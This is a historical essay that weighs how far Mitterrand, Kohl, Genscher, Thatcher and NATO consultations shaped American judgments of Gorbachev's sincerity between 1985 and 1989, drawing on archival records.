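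A Soviet spokesman told journalists that the first private conversation, on 7 July, had covered bilateral matters. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation Between Mikhail S. Gorbachev and Francois Mitterand* (1986), a translated Soviet record, records them talking mainly about the Americans that day. Gorbachev argued that Washington did not really fear Soviet nuclear weapons, because both sides knew that an attack would bring retaliation. In his view, it feared an economically successful Soviet Union. He said that Washington therefore hoped to exhaust the country in a technological race, believing that Moscow needed a "breathing spell" and would give way under a little more pressure, and that this would fail.

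Mitterrand replied that he did not judge the American administration so harshly. He accepted that the arms industry and the military put it under heavy pressure, and that its "imperial claims" suited the national mood. But he thought Reagan, though a product of his milieu, was "not without common sense and intuition", and escaped his advisers' contradictory arguments by rising "into the sphere of prophecies". Mitterrand said American diplomats and politicians were more open to Soviet arguments than the arms industry was, so Gorbachev should see the situation as frozen but capable of changing.

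He then said he had asked the Americans whether they wanted to let the Soviet Union spend less on defence and more on its economy, or to exhaust it with an arms race that forced its leaders to put ever more resources into weapons. The transcript ends before any answer is given.

This was a good question about American sincerity, because SDI and the American offers of arms reductions could serve either purpose. Someone who only wanted to reassure Gorbachev would have given a comforting answer. Mitterrand also defended Reagan but conceded several of Gorbachev's complaints, and he reminded Gorbachev that France had recently opposed Washington over Libya. His reserved account of Reagan was probably more believable than Thatcher's warm one. It was also risky, because he confirmed to a rival that Washington was divided and told him which Americans were more likely to listen.

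Two days later Gorbachev and Mitterrand drove to Star City, where the Soviet Union trained its cosmonauts, and discussed Lenin on the way. In the Gorbachev Foundation's *Беседа М.С. Горбачева с Ф. Миттераном по пути в Звездный городок* (1986), Gorbachev says he often rereads Lenin. He admires how Lenin mastered events within months of returning to Russia in 1917, although even his own party sometimes failed to understand him. Mitterrand agrees that Lenin knew how to persuade people, even when isolated within the party. Thatcher would have started an argument, whereas Mitterrand, as a socialist, could let Gorbachev talk about a leader who had to win over his own party, as Gorbachev also had to in 1986. But Gorbachev may simply have picked a subject he thought would please a French socialist.

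### What reached the White House

Mitterrand was gloomy in public after the visit. He said it was impossible to tell whether or when a summit would take place, and that diplomacy still had "a lot of work to do". Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik three months later.

The Reagan Library's *CO051 (France)* (2024), a folder of White House papers, contains a more useful version of his opinion. On 23 July 1986, national security adviser John Poindexter sent Reagan a briefing for a five-minute meeting with Jacques Chaban-Delmas, the president of the French National Assembly. Tyrus Cobb of the National Security Council staff had drafted it. Poindexter wrote that Chaban-Delmas believed "like Mitterrand" that the Soviet economy was in distress and that Gorbachev "therefore, sincerely wishes" to restore détente and reach an arms control agreement.

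Two weeks after Mitterrand left Moscow, Reagan's staff wrote that he believed Gorbachev was sincere. Poindexter did not record when or how Mitterrand had said so, and Mitterrand may have said it in New York, before he saw Gorbachev. The White House paper mentioned his belief only in passing, since it was about someone else.

Mitterrand's reasoning, as Poindexter summarised it, rested on the Soviet economy. Gorbachev had spent part of 7 July denying that his country needed a rest, so Mitterrand was not just repeating his host. Fey and Ramsay argue that a go-between who only carries the parties' own claims adds little. But economic distress was weak evidence of sincerity, since a leader who only wanted a rest from the competition would also have sought an agreement. It could also support the policy that worried Gorbachev, because an official who wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union would have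 taken the distress as a sign that the pressure was working.

Chaban-Delmas had been a close friend of Mitterrand's for more than forty years, so he was not clearly an independent second witness, though he might seem a more persuasive one because Poindexter described him as a fierce anti-communist and a strong supporter of NATO. Reagan's staff also already believed what he was coming to say. The talking points prepared for Reagan contained the same argument, that Soviet economic conditions gave Gorbachev an incentive to seek a more stable relationship.

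Other French conservatives were much less friendly to Gorbachev. In February 1987 he offered to negotiate on INF separately from SDI, and that spring the talks turned to the double zero proposal, which also covered shorter-range missiles. Wenkel reports that the French defence minister, André Giraud, called Gorbachev's plan a "European Munich", after the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Chirac also doubted double zero, but Mitterrand supported it, so Washington could find a French authority for either view.

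By the end of 1987 Reagan no longer needed Mitterrand's impressions of Gorbachev and was offering his own. According to the American record in Thatcher's online archive, he telephoned Mitterrand on 11 December, after the Washington summit, and said Gorbachev had seemed very confident and "not at all like a political leader who was under fire". Reagan added that close consultation among the allies had shown Gorbachev he could not split them.

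### Kohl and the Goebbels remark

Kohl's best-known judgment of Gorbachev appeared in Newsweek in October 1986, soon after Reykjavik. He called Gorbachev a modern communist leader who understood public relations, and added that Goebbels had been an expert in public relations too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Apparently Compares Gorbachev and Goebbels*, the Soviet ambassador demanded an explanation on the Thursday of that week, while Kohl was in the United States for talks with Reagan's government.

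Kohl's spokesman said that Kohl had not compared Gorbachev to Goebbels, and had only meant that a successful publicity campaign does not necessarily have good policies behind it. That was a fair warning about a leader whose manner had impressed so many visitors, but nobody was likely to discuss it on its merits after Kohl had mentioned Goebbels.

On 6 November Kohl told the Bundestag that Newsweek had misquoted him. The magazine then played its tape to reporters in Bonn. The Los Angeles Times' *Kohl's Denial Conflicts With Newsweek Tape* reported that Kohl could be heard making the remark in German and that somebody laughed. His press spokesman had seen a transcript before publication and, instead of cutting the passage, had suggested adding a phrase telling Americans who Goebbels was. Kohl said he regretted the impression that he had made a comparison, and distanced himself from it. The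 same day, Kohl (1986) reported to the Bundestag on his talks in Washington in a statement published as *Zusammenarbeit im Bündnis*.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had already complained to Genscher when they met in Vienna that week. Moscow then cancelled four ministerial exchanges with Bonn in two weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition Partner Chides Kohl Party on Soviet Ties, Terrorism*, Genscher blamed Kohl's language and told his party that nobody should take the cancellations lightly. Leaders of Kohl's own party accused Moscow of trying to influence the federal election of 25 January. Kohl did not soften at once, and said in Munich that the Soviet leaders did not want war in Europe but wanted to "breed fear and anxiety".

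The cancellations show how a rival can punish an unfavourable witness. Bonn needed Soviet goodwill for its dealings with East Germany, so insulting Moscow hurt it more than it would have hurt Washington. Anyone who heard West Germans praise Gorbachev after November 1986 had to consider that they might be repairing the damage.

### Genscher at Davos

Genscher gave the opposite advice at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 1 February 1987, a week after the coalition won re-election. He said the West should take Gorbachev at his word. The Dutch essayist Sandberg thought West Germany's response to Gorbachev was fundamentally important to NATO because the country was divided, lay in the middle of Europe and supplied much of the alliance's military strength.

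Genscher's phrase "Take him at his word" could mean testing Gorbachev as well as trusting him. Genscher later added, "And let's keep him to his word." In the Los Angeles Times' *Bonn's Genscher Views Gorbachev Reforms as 'Historic Opportunity'*, an aide explained that Genscher wanted a treaty that would commit the Soviets to arms control "whatever happens to Gorbachev". On this reading, the West could accept Gorbachev's offers and see whether he carried them out, without first deciding whether he was sincere, and a treaty would still bind Moscow if he fell from power. The policy therefore depended less on Genscher's ability to judge character than his critics supposed.

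The critics had a point, though, about the test's risks. A government risks little by answering an offer to negotiate, but it may regret dismantling missiles to find out whether its rival is honest. Genscher also spoke of a "historic opportunity" that the West must not let slip, which suggests that he had already reached a conclusion.

American and British conservatives distrusted Genscher. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1989 that some thought him naive and willing to risk NATO's defences to help his small party, while others suspected that he wanted to make West Germany neutral in order to unify the country. Washington also opposed his call for early talks on short-range missiles. Thanner (1994), in *Hans Dietrich Genscher and the CSCE Process*, calls him the first to actively encourage trusting Gorbachev and notes that critics derided his generosity towards Eastern Europe as appeasement.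 Yet Genscher had supported the Pershing II deployment, and in 1981 he threatened to resign if his party refused to back him. His record on missiles was much like Mitterrand's, but it did less for his reputation in Washington.

American officials still dealt with him. The *Dokumentenverzeichnis*, an annotated list of West German foreign ministry documents for 1987, records a visit to Bonn by Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who was deeply sceptical of arms agreements. They saw Kohl on 25 February and Genscher on 26 February. According to the summaries, the talks concerned SDI and the ABM Treaty. Neither summary mentions Gorbachev's character or intentions. The two men had come to explain American policy, and Genscher's opinion of Gorbachev does not seem to have been on the agenda.

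The speech was received more warmly elsewhere. On 4 March the head of the West German delegation to the Vienna conference on European security and cooperation reported that it had helped his delegation. Genscher had also met Vadim Zagladin, a senior official of the Soviet Communist Party, on 17 February to discuss reform, arms control and a possible visit to Moscow by the West German president. The election was over by then, so Moscow might have resumed contact anyway. But public praise for Gorbachev helped West German diplomats, and would have helped them even if it had been mistaken.

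### The split in Bonn

Documents from early 1987 show how far the argument over Gorbachev had become an argument over the foreign ministry. On 7 January Konrad Seitz, a senior official there, examined how Gorbachev had redefined "peaceful coexistence", the old Soviet term for competing with the West without war, and asked whether this concealed a fundamental revision of Soviet foreign policy. On 23 January Seitz described how the Christian Social Union (CSU), the Bavarian sister party of Kohl's Christian Democrats, was criticising the ministry's policies on defence, on Germany and the East, and on the Third World. Three days later, after the election, Genscher wrote to Kohl to assure him of his friendship.

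Kohl first signalled a shift in a speech on 18 March, when he presented his new government's programme to the Bundestag. "We take him at his word," he said of Gorbachev, repeating the words Genscher had used at Davos. He said Bonn would take any real chances for disarmament that Gorbachev's course offered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ready for Closer Ties With Kremlin, Kohl Says*, he added that any arms agreement must consider short-range missiles and leave the West secure against the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces.

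This was a government programme, and Kohl needed Genscher's party to stay in office, so the sentence is weak evidence of what he privately believed. Thatcher consulted Kohl and Mitterrand on 23 March, on her way to Moscow, and found Mitterrand much more enthusiastic about Gorbachev than Kohl was, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Her notes on the conversation with Kohl include the phrase "Mr G running high risk policy". Kohl could have doubted that Gorbachev would survive while thinking him perfectly sincere.

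The two men also disagreed about missiles. Geiger points out in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* that their coalition owed its existence to the quarrel over NATO's 1979 decision. On 5 March Genscher wrote to Shultz that Bonn wanted further negotiations on shorter-range missiles. On 3 April Kohl discussed INF with Richard Burt, by then the American ambassador in Bonn. He wanted to avoid an argument over a possible Soviet offer to abolish the shorter-range missiles, and suggested that the treaty might not limit them at all. According to Thanner, the Christian Democrats were close to panic at the prospect of a Europe without nuclear weapons. Franz Josef Strauss, the leader of the CSU, said that double zero would "naturally mean a decoupling of America from Europe".

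Bonn accepted double zero later that year and gave up its plans to modernise its own Pershing IA missiles. This was a sacrifice for Kohl's party and a stronger commitment than his speech in March. However, it gave Washington little new evidence, because the Americans already wanted the treaty.

Genscher kept up his Soviet contacts. In late October, days after Shultz visited Moscow, Zagladin came to West Germany as a guest of its Communist Party. *Gespräch zwischen Genscher und Sagladin* (Genscher and Zagladin, 1987), the official record of their meeting, shows that they discussed the arms talks and that Genscher asked whether Gorbachev would go to Washington before the end of the year. Genscher also met Reagan at the White House, where they discussed the INF Treaty and Shevardnadze's visit to Bonn, according to a listing in Thatcher's online archive.

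### Kohl's conversion, October 1988 to June 1989

Kohl first met Gorbachev privately in Moscow in October 1988. He therefore made both his 1986 insult and his friendlier remarks of 1987 before he had assessed Gorbachev for himself.

The visit looked cold from outside. Time's *A Toast* described an impassive Gorbachev standing beside a wooden-faced Kohl and announcing, "The ice has been broken." Kohl had brought seventy leading businessmen, who offered the Soviet Union a $1.7 billion line of credit and some thirty trade agreements worth about $1.5 billion.

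Gorbachev's adviser Chernyaev saw something different in the private meeting, which he attended with Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik. In *Excerpt from the Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev* (1988), he wrote that both leaders were trying to speak "as one human being to another", that he physically felt they were entering a new world, and that Gorbachev was carrying out his ideas "with all earnestness and sincerity". Chernyaev admired Gorbachev and worked for him, but he had little reason to flatter him in a private diary. Washington could not read that page, but it would have learned more about Gorbachev's sincerity from it than from most of what the allies said.

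By June 1989, when Gorbachev visited Bonn, Kohl was explaining the new American president to him. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between M. S. Gorbachev and Chancellor of FRG* (1989), again a Soviet record, Kohl called Bush loyal and intellectual, with "a more European vision of things than Reagan had". Gorbachev complained that several of Bush's recent speeches reminded him of Reagan's talk of a crusade against socialism. "Where is Bush genuine, and where is Bush rhetorical?" he asked. As a friend of both sides who had known Bush for years, Kohl might have hoped to answer that question. He replied, "We will wait and see," and predicted progress on disarmament.

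Kohl also told Gorbachev that he and Teltschik had come away discouraged from a three-hour conversation with Reagan in 1979, because Reagan seemed to understand nothing about Europe. Yet Reagan later found common ground with Gorbachev. Either Kohl had misjudged Reagan or Reagan had changed in office. Both possibilities are reasons to doubt that a long first conversation can predict what a politician will do.

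Kohl and Gorbachev agreed to keep in direct contact, with Teltschik and Chernyaev as their personal envoys. Kohl said that his government now felt much closer to Moscow than to East Berlin, and insisted repeatedly that he was doing nothing to destabilise East Germany. He had more to gain from Gorbachev's goodwill than any other Western leader, which Bush had reason to bear in mind when Kohl and Mitterrand advised him about Gorbachev that year.

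### How much the three witnesses added

Genscher's praise for Gorbachev was predictable, so it should have done little to persuade a sceptic. His testimony would have been striking only if he had lost faith in Gorbachev. His best contribution was proposing to test Gorbachev, which did not require anyone to trust Genscher.

Kohl changed his language about Gorbachev when his coalition, his exporters and his policy towards East Germany all gave him reasons to. This weakens his testimony, although a former sceptic would normally be more persuasive, and Kohl had shown in 1986 that he was willing to think badly of Gorbachev. He warmed to Gorbachev only later, after Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty and begun to withdraw from Afghanistan, and by then the Americans had seen the same evidence as he had.

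Mitterrand was the strongest witness of the three. He had dealt with Gorbachev repeatedly, had refused what Gorbachev most wanted from France, and kept his doubts until the summer of 1986. He formed his opinion early enough for Reagan to use it before Reykjavik. His weakness was that he wanted France to be at the centre of East-West diplomacy.

Mitterrand's judgment of Gorbachev was partly independent of Thatcher's. Védrine writes in *Les relations entre le Président Mitterrand et Mme Thatcher* that the two ought to have detested each other, since she followed free-market economists and he led an alliance of Socialists and Communists. They came to respect each other instead. Two people with such different politics are unlikely to have misread Gorbachev for the same ideological reason, although both led small nuclear powers and shared an interest in keeping their weapons out of the talks.

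They also discussed Gorbachev with one another. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *France* lists a letter about Mitterrand's Moscow talks of July 1986, in which Thatcher told him that his opinion of Gorbachev and his aims was very close to hers. Genscher discussed Gorbachev's personality and policies with Mitterrand in Paris five days after the Davos speech, and Soviet reform with Howe later the same month. In the worked example, a second witness who only repeats the first adds nothing. None of these people was just repeating another, but each knew the others' opinions.

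The larger problem is that they all reasoned from the weakness of the Soviet economy. Thatcher told Reagan in 1984 that the Russians feared the cost of another round of competition. Mitterrand and Chaban-Delmas argued from Soviet economic distress. Genscher told Howe in 1986 that Gorbachev's basic interest was to modernise a country that could otherwise never compete with the West. Reagan's staff had the same idea in their talking points. If it was wrong to infer a sincere wish for peace from a weak economy, they all made the same mistake. Only what each had personally seen of Gorbachev could count as separate evidence.

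Even Thatcher had trouble separating the others' views from her own. In her memoirs she wrote that Mitterrand was staunchly opposed in March 1987 to removing nuclear weapons from Europe. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation, which holds her notes, now thinks this was a mistake. The first four pages of the notes seem to be what she planned to say to him, and only the last two record the conversation. Powell's official record shows that they had not even agreed on what "denuclearisation" meant.

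## What NATO consultations certified and what they held back

NATO consultations let Washington hear from all fifteen of its allies at once, and their opinions of Gorbachev together ought to have been better evidence than Thatcher's or Mitterrand's alone. But the allies came mainly to discuss missiles and seldom told the Americans whether they thought he was sincere.

### How Washington consulted its allies

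The North Atlantic Council was NATO's main decision-making body. Ambassadors attended its routine meetings, foreign ministers usually came twice a year, and heads of government came on special occasions. Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, chaired it as secretary general from 1984 to 1988.

Defence ministers met separately in the Nuclear Planning Group, which France did not attend. According to the National Security Archive, in October 1977 this group turned a task force on nuclear weapons in Europe into the High Level Group, whose officials studied which missiles NATO needed. The Special Consultative Group, chaired by an American official, dealt with the negotiations over those missiles. In December 1985 it backed an American plan to limit each superpower to 140 INF launchers in Europe, the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Allies Endorse U.S. Plan for Limits on Missiles in Europe*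 reported.

The Americans did the negotiating, so they usually had the most to tell. The British had also decided early on not to take an independent line. In April 1982 their ambassador in Moscow, Curtis Keeble, suggested that British and Soviet experts discuss the balance of INF missiles. According to Barton, in *The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies?*, London refused partly because Washington might suspect Britain of applying pressure "by the back door". Barton adds that any difference among the allies would have given Moscow a chance to divide them. When governments hide their disagreements for this reason, they protect the alliance but make their agreement harder to interpret.

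### Before and after Geneva, 1985

In the autumn of 1985 Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear weapons if Washington virtually abandoned SDI. On 15 October Shultz briefed the allies in Brussels on the coming summit, and several foreign ministers pressed him to make a counter-offer. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Urge U.S. to Make New Arms Offer*, Genscher urged him not to reject the proposal flatly, and the Dutch minister wanted a quick response. The Belgian minister, Leo Tindemans, agreed that Washington should answer, although he saw little value in the substance of Moscow's proposal.

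The ministers were judging Gorbachev's offer, and they could recommend answering it without trusting him. They also had some distrust of Washington, because McFarlane had just suggested that the ABM Treaty might allow tests of new space weapons. Shultz had to assure them that the United States would keep to a narrow reading of the treaty.

Reagan flew to Brussels straight from the summit on 21 November. A White House planning memorandum, *The Trip of the President to Brussels, Belgium* (Henkel, 1985), had recommended the stop as good for relations with the allies. The American record, in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Reagan report to meeting of NATO Leaders* (1985), covers ninety minutes, much of which Reagan spent describing Gorbachev. He said that Gorbachev was decisive and energetic, often spoke without a script, believed deeply in the Soviet system, and wrongly supposed that American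 prosperity depended on military spending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Flexible, Reagan Tells Allies*, he also told the allies that he had found Gorbachev much more flexible than he expected, so the endorsement at this meeting went from Reagan to the allies.

Fifteen allied representatives replied. Most congratulated him and asked about INF, SDI or regional conflicts. Only Thatcher and Bettino Craxi, the Italian prime minister, said much about whether the new Soviet leadership was a real change. Craxi thought that Gorbachev might bring changes in time, but that the West had to test him and should expect disappointments. Thatcher said the leadership's presentation and style had changed "but the substance appears the same". She predicted a year of propaganda in which Moscow would promise radical cuts in return for the end of SDI.

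Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that Gorbachev's style at Chequers revealed more than the substance of what he said, but in Brussels she gave more weight to the substance. The allies had encouraged Washington in October to negotiate, and now Thatcher, their most prominent witness to Gorbachev, was warning against euphoria.

### After Reykjavik, 1986

European governments had been uneasy about disarmament since January 1986, when Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Reagan sent Nitze to consult them in February, and the historian Stephan Kieninger writes that Nitze brought back negative views. Some opponents of removing intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe feared that it would separate Europe's defence from America's. Thatcher told Nitze that eliminating the missiles only in Europe would call into question NATO's reasons for deploying them.

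These objections would have applied even if Gorbachev had meant every word. In January Shultz had complained to his arms control staff that the British, French, Dutch and Belgians were trying to talk Reagan out of abolition. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, also find that Reagan and Shultz took the Soviet plan seriously but met "staunch resistance" from the allies and within their own government.

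The White House prepared the allies for the October summit in Reykjavik. Sommer (1986), in *Reykjavik*, set out a plan for a presidential message to them on 7 October and a briefing in Brussels by Ridgway and Nitze two days later. Hansard (1986) records a British minister confirming to Parliament that senior American officials had briefed the Council shortly before the summit. But nobody could have warned the allies that the two leaders would discuss eliminating all nuclear weapons within ten years, because even Shultz had expected no major breakthrough.

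Shultz went to Brussels on 13 October, the day after the summit ended. According to a British telegram listed in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKDEL NATO telegram 283 to FCO* (2015), he told the Council that there was a sense beneath the disappointment that far-reaching agreements had become possible. He also asked the allies to stay united and said there should be no criticism of the president's efforts, according to the summary in NonPro Archive's *Pages 220-223 from FCO 82-1724* (2023).

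In NATO's *Press Statement Following the Meeting of the North Atlantic Council* (1986), Carrington expressed the allies' "warm appreciation" to Reagan and urged the negotiators to follow up what he had achieved. He added that difficulties in one area should not hold up progress in another, an indirect criticism of Gorbachev for making an INF agreement depend on SDI.

Thatcher was much less appreciative in private. She told Reagan by telephone that day that eliminating nuclear weapons would strike at the heart of NATO's strategy. Yet the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *FCO minute to No.10* (2015) records that the Foreign Office also drafted a message from her to Reagan meant "to deny Gorbachev the easy propaganda points". Officials writing for that purpose will sound supportive whatever their prime minister thinks of the summit.

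The Nuclear Planning Group came closer to testing Gorbachev's word when it met on 21 and 22 October, because the defence ministers compared his conduct with a specific promise. At Geneva he had promised not to link an INF agreement to other weapons. He had since made that link, and the ministers agreed to hold him to his promise (Los Angeles Times (1986)). He dropped the link four months later.

In December the allied foreign ministers supported an INF agreement and a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons. They distanced themselves from Reagan's proposal to eliminate all ballistic missiles, and Shultz conceded that some of them were very sceptical of it (*NATO Backs 2 Arms Control Goals of U.S*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). In their communiqué, they also noted the continuing growth of Soviet forces (NATO). Fulci reported to Rome that Shultz's address had set off a debate in the closed session,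 with the allies split into two camps over the pace of disarmament (*Telegram by Permanent Representative to NATO Fulci*, 1986). After Reykjavik the allies mostly pushed Washington towards caution, but they worried more about Reagan's plan than about Gorbachev's honesty.

### The second zero, 1987

The allies next argued over the second half of double zero, the removal of missiles with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. When Shultz visited Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev offered to eliminate them, but Shultz insisted on consulting NATO first. According to the record that Kieninger quotes, Gorbachev replied that the allies were "like a cat walking around a bowl of hot porridge".

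According to Geiger, Shultz told the Council that if it rejected the Soviet offer, NATO would have to modernise its own shorter-range missiles. The High Level Group discussed this in Albuquerque later that month. One possibility was the Pershing IB, a Pershing II with one of its two stages removed. The officials saw a strong case for keeping the option, but thought it made little sense to refuse the offer unless NATO might really deploy the missile. They reached no final conclusion, and neither Shultz's warning nor their discussion required anyone to decide whether Gorbachev was sincere.

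In May Kohl and Thatcher quarrelled over the missiles that would remain. Kohl pointed out that weapons with ranges below 500 kilometres would leave Germany uniquely exposed, and wanted to negotiate about them. Thatcher wanted no further nuclear cuts in Europe until the Soviet Union had eliminated its chemical weapons and given up its advantage in conventional forces. On 15 May Kohl's office announced, without consulting the allies or Genscher's ministry, that the Geneva talks should cover every range from zero to 1,000 kilometres. The next day some newspapers reported that he opposed the zero option, while others said he wanted a total one.

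His possible supporters were already leaving him. At a Nuclear Planning Group meeting in Norway that month, the British defence secretary, George Younger, conditionally accepted the second zero. Geiger attributes this mainly to Thatcher's approaching election. Italy followed, Mitterrand made clear that France would not object, and Bonn gave in on 1 June. Howe later told Parliament that Britain had been "one of the main architects" of the agreement (Hansard (1987)). In August, Kohl also gave up West Germany's own Pershing IA missiles. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that he was bowing to public opinion and to pressure within his government.

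The foreign ministers approved the second zero in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 June. Shultz told a television interviewer that he would report the allies' views to Reagan, who would then decide, according to Papers Past's *N.A.T.O. talks should allow arms cuts*. Reagan announced on 15 June that he would propose the second zero to Moscow, after the cautious allies had delayed him by about eight weeks.

NATO's *Statement on the Ministerial Meeting of the North Atlantic Council* (1987) contains the plainest joint judgment of Soviet intentions from these years. The ministers noted "some encouraging signs" and agreed that "the final test will be Soviet conduct", on everything from human rights to arms control. Thatcher had set much the same standard at Chequers. It was sensible, but too broad for Gorbachev to clearly pass or fail. Strauss, the Bavarian conservative, had suggested a more specific test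 in February, when he wrote that a sincere Soviet leadership would withdraw from Afghanistan.

In December, after the INF Treaty was signed, Shultz told the allied foreign ministers that the change in relations with Moscow was "profound" but did not mean the Russians would "roll over and be nice to us". As in 1985, the allies were hearing an American's assessment of Gorbachev.

### Brussels, May 1989

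Bush spent his first months as president reviewing policy towards Moscow before the allied leaders met in Brussels on 29 and 30 May 1989. In their declaration, reprinted in the United Nations' *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), the leaders welcomed Soviet reforms that had brought more openness and greater respect for human rights. "But much remains to be done," they added. They were still waiting for Moscow to carry out its announced shift of resources from the military to the civilian economy.

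They also proposed a demanding test, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would each keep no more than about 275,000 ground and air troops outside their own territory in Europe. This would require Moscow to withdraw some 325,000 troops from Eastern Europe, and the allies wanted an agreement within a year. An insincere leader could easily have welcomed the proposal but would have found it hard to carry out.

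The declaration encouraged Washington to engage with Moscow without fully trusting it. But it is weak evidence of allied influence, because Bush himself had brought the plan for troop cuts to Brussels. The leaders also adopted a common policy on arms control that the foreign ministers had commissioned at Reykjavik two years earlier, according to NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty Organization communique* (1989). Because the alliance needed two years to agree on its own policy, it was unlikely to reach a timely verdict on Gorbachev.

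### Wedge-driving and Gorbachev's popularity

Washington had reason to notice which allies Moscow was courting, since even an insincere rival would court them. Geiger writes that after West Germany accepted the Pershing II, Moscow ignored Kohl's invitations and turned to Paris and London. It also received Willy Brandt, the leader of the Social Democratic opposition, two months after Gorbachev took power. A careful American official would therefore have discounted some of the praise from Thatcher and Mitterrand, and some of the hostility from Kohl, whom Moscow had snubbed.

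Allied consultation was supposed to protect against this. The Norwegian prime minister, Kåre Willoch, told Reagan in November 1985 that it had kept the Soviet Union from dividing the allies over the Geneva arms talks, and Reagan said something similar to Mitterrand two years later. Allied consent reassured Washington that it could accept an offer without breaking up the alliance, but it couldn't rule out that Moscow had hoped for a split. The second zero divided Kohl's coalition and set him against Thatcher, whatever Gorbachev intended. The allies agreed to it partly because Washington wanted them to. The terms were better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than allied consent was, because the Soviet Union had many more shorter-range missiles than NATO and would have to destroy more.

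Less evidence supports the claim that Gorbachev's popularity in Europe led American officials to discount European opinion. In his July 1987 paper, Carlucci did complain that Thatcher was adding to that popularity. "Genscherism" had become a term of abuse in Washington, and one of Genscher's officials recalled that members of a NATO advisory group criticised the Davos speech for going too far. But Genscher's attachment to détente and his doubts about SDI had also made the Americans wary of him.

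European governments were also often more cautious than Reagan. In the spring of 1987 he had to overcome Kohl's reluctance to disarm, and public enthusiasm in Europe helped him. Most West Germans wanted the missiles gone, and Kohl's party lost its absolute majority in Rhineland-Palatinate two days after his muddled announcement about the missiles. Washington and the European public both supported the second zero, though some American officials distrusted Europeans who praised Gorbachev.

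### Why a joint statement is weaker evidence than a frank report

Sommer received Thatcher's private paper of December 1984 with a request to limit its circulation. After the Brussels meeting of November 1985, he recommended sending the record to the State and Defense Departments. He explained that it was not sensitive because much of what the leaders had said was already in the press.

Thatcher could mix praise with warnings in the private paper, and Reagan could weigh her impressions against her known opinions and ask her the basis for those impressions. Nobody can question a communiqué like that. Every government has to accept its wording, so drafters tend to remove disputed judgments, which are often the ones Washington would have learned the most from.

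The recipient may also help write the text. In October 1985, Reagan asked Thatcher to support a statement on Soviet violations intended for the Nuclear Planning Group's communiqué. A president who obtains such a statement learns that his allies will support him in public, but the opinion of Moscow in it is his own government's.

Such a text can add little. Suppose the allies would issue a mildly encouraging statement with probability 0.95 if the rival were sincere and 0.9 if he were not. A president who put the probability of sincerity at 0.2 before reading the statement would put it at 0.21 afterward. Fifteen allied signatures would not raise it further, because all the allies would be signing the same compromise.

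Washington learns more from a joint statement when the allies withhold something it wants, as they did over ballistic missiles in December 1986. They took no such stand on Gorbachev, whose name does not appear in the Brussels press statement of 1986, the Reykjavik statement of 1987 or the Brussels declaration of 1989.

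## How far allied testimony changed American minds under Reagan and Bush

Historians who think Thatcher changed Reagan's mind about Gorbachev rely heavily on two recollections. Shultz described her visit to Camp David in a memoir extract held in Thatcher's online archive and wrote, "The president had immense confidence in her, and her views carried great weight." Reagan recalled, in a passage Grachev takes from one of Brown's books, that she had told him Gorbachev was different from the other Kremlin leaders and that there was "a chance for a great opening". He added that she was "proven exactly right".

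Brown makes the fullest argument for Thatcher's influence. Reagan called her a "soulmate" on several occasions, and "when she spoke well of someone, he listened". Howe and Denis Healey, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, saw the same promise in Gorbachev, but neither had her standing with Reagan. Her support for the American officials who wanted to engage with Moscow mattered because she was as anti-communist as Reagan. Grachev calls her recommendation "extremely important". Wulzer, in *Anglo-American Relations and Gorbachev's perestroika*, goes furthest, calling the Thatcher factor "decisive" in shaping Reagan's favourable view of Gorbachev.

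Grachev and Wulzer quote the same two recollections, so their agreement adds little to what Shultz and Reagan wrote. Shultz's sentence is about Thatcher's views in general. In the next paragraph he wrote that she was enthusiastic about Gorbachev, but that her "real purpose" was to give her opinion on his own coming meeting with Gromyko. Reagan wrote his recollection after events had proved her right. The American record of her private talk with Reagan at Camp David, also in her online archive, contains no prediction of a great opening. She may have been more hopeful on another occasion, or Reagan may have remembered her as more hopeful than she was.

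Thatcher could have influenced Washington in three ways, and the evidence is different for each. She could have changed what Reagan believed about Gorbachev, helped bring about an early meeting between the two men, or strengthened the officials who wanted to negotiate.

### What Reagan believed about Gorbachev

On 19 April 1985, four months after Camp David, Reagan met Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador in Moscow. Reagan wrote in his diary that Hartman had confirmed his belief that Gorbachev "will be as tough as any of their leaders". He reasoned that the Politburo would never have chosen a man who was not "a confirmed ideologue". This reasoning applied to anyone the Politburo chose, so nothing Gorbachev did at Chequers could have counted against it.

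Reagan could have accepted everything in Thatcher's report and still written the entry. She had told him that Gorbachev was completely loyal to the Soviet system, and a loyal communist who argues well can also be tough. But the entry is hard to reconcile with Reagan's later memory of hearing about a great opening from someone whose judgment he trusted.

Matlock, who coordinated Soviet policy at the White House, later wrote a history of these years. According to a Brookings review of it, *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2004), Reagan assumed that Gorbachev would be "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals" but was prepared to test Thatcher's first impression. This account of her influence is more believable than Wulzer's, and testing her impression was roughly what her evidence justified.

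### Whether she brought the first meeting closer

Reagan had publicly called for dialogue with Moscow eleven months before Gorbachev came to Chequers. In his address of 16 January 1984, which the Reagan Library (1984) reproduces, he proposed that the two governments address regional conflicts, reduce arms and build a better working relationship. He said the two sides' dislike of each other's systems was "no reason to refuse to talk". He ended by imagining a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and talking about their children. That December, Thatcher made much the same case for doing business with Gorbachev.

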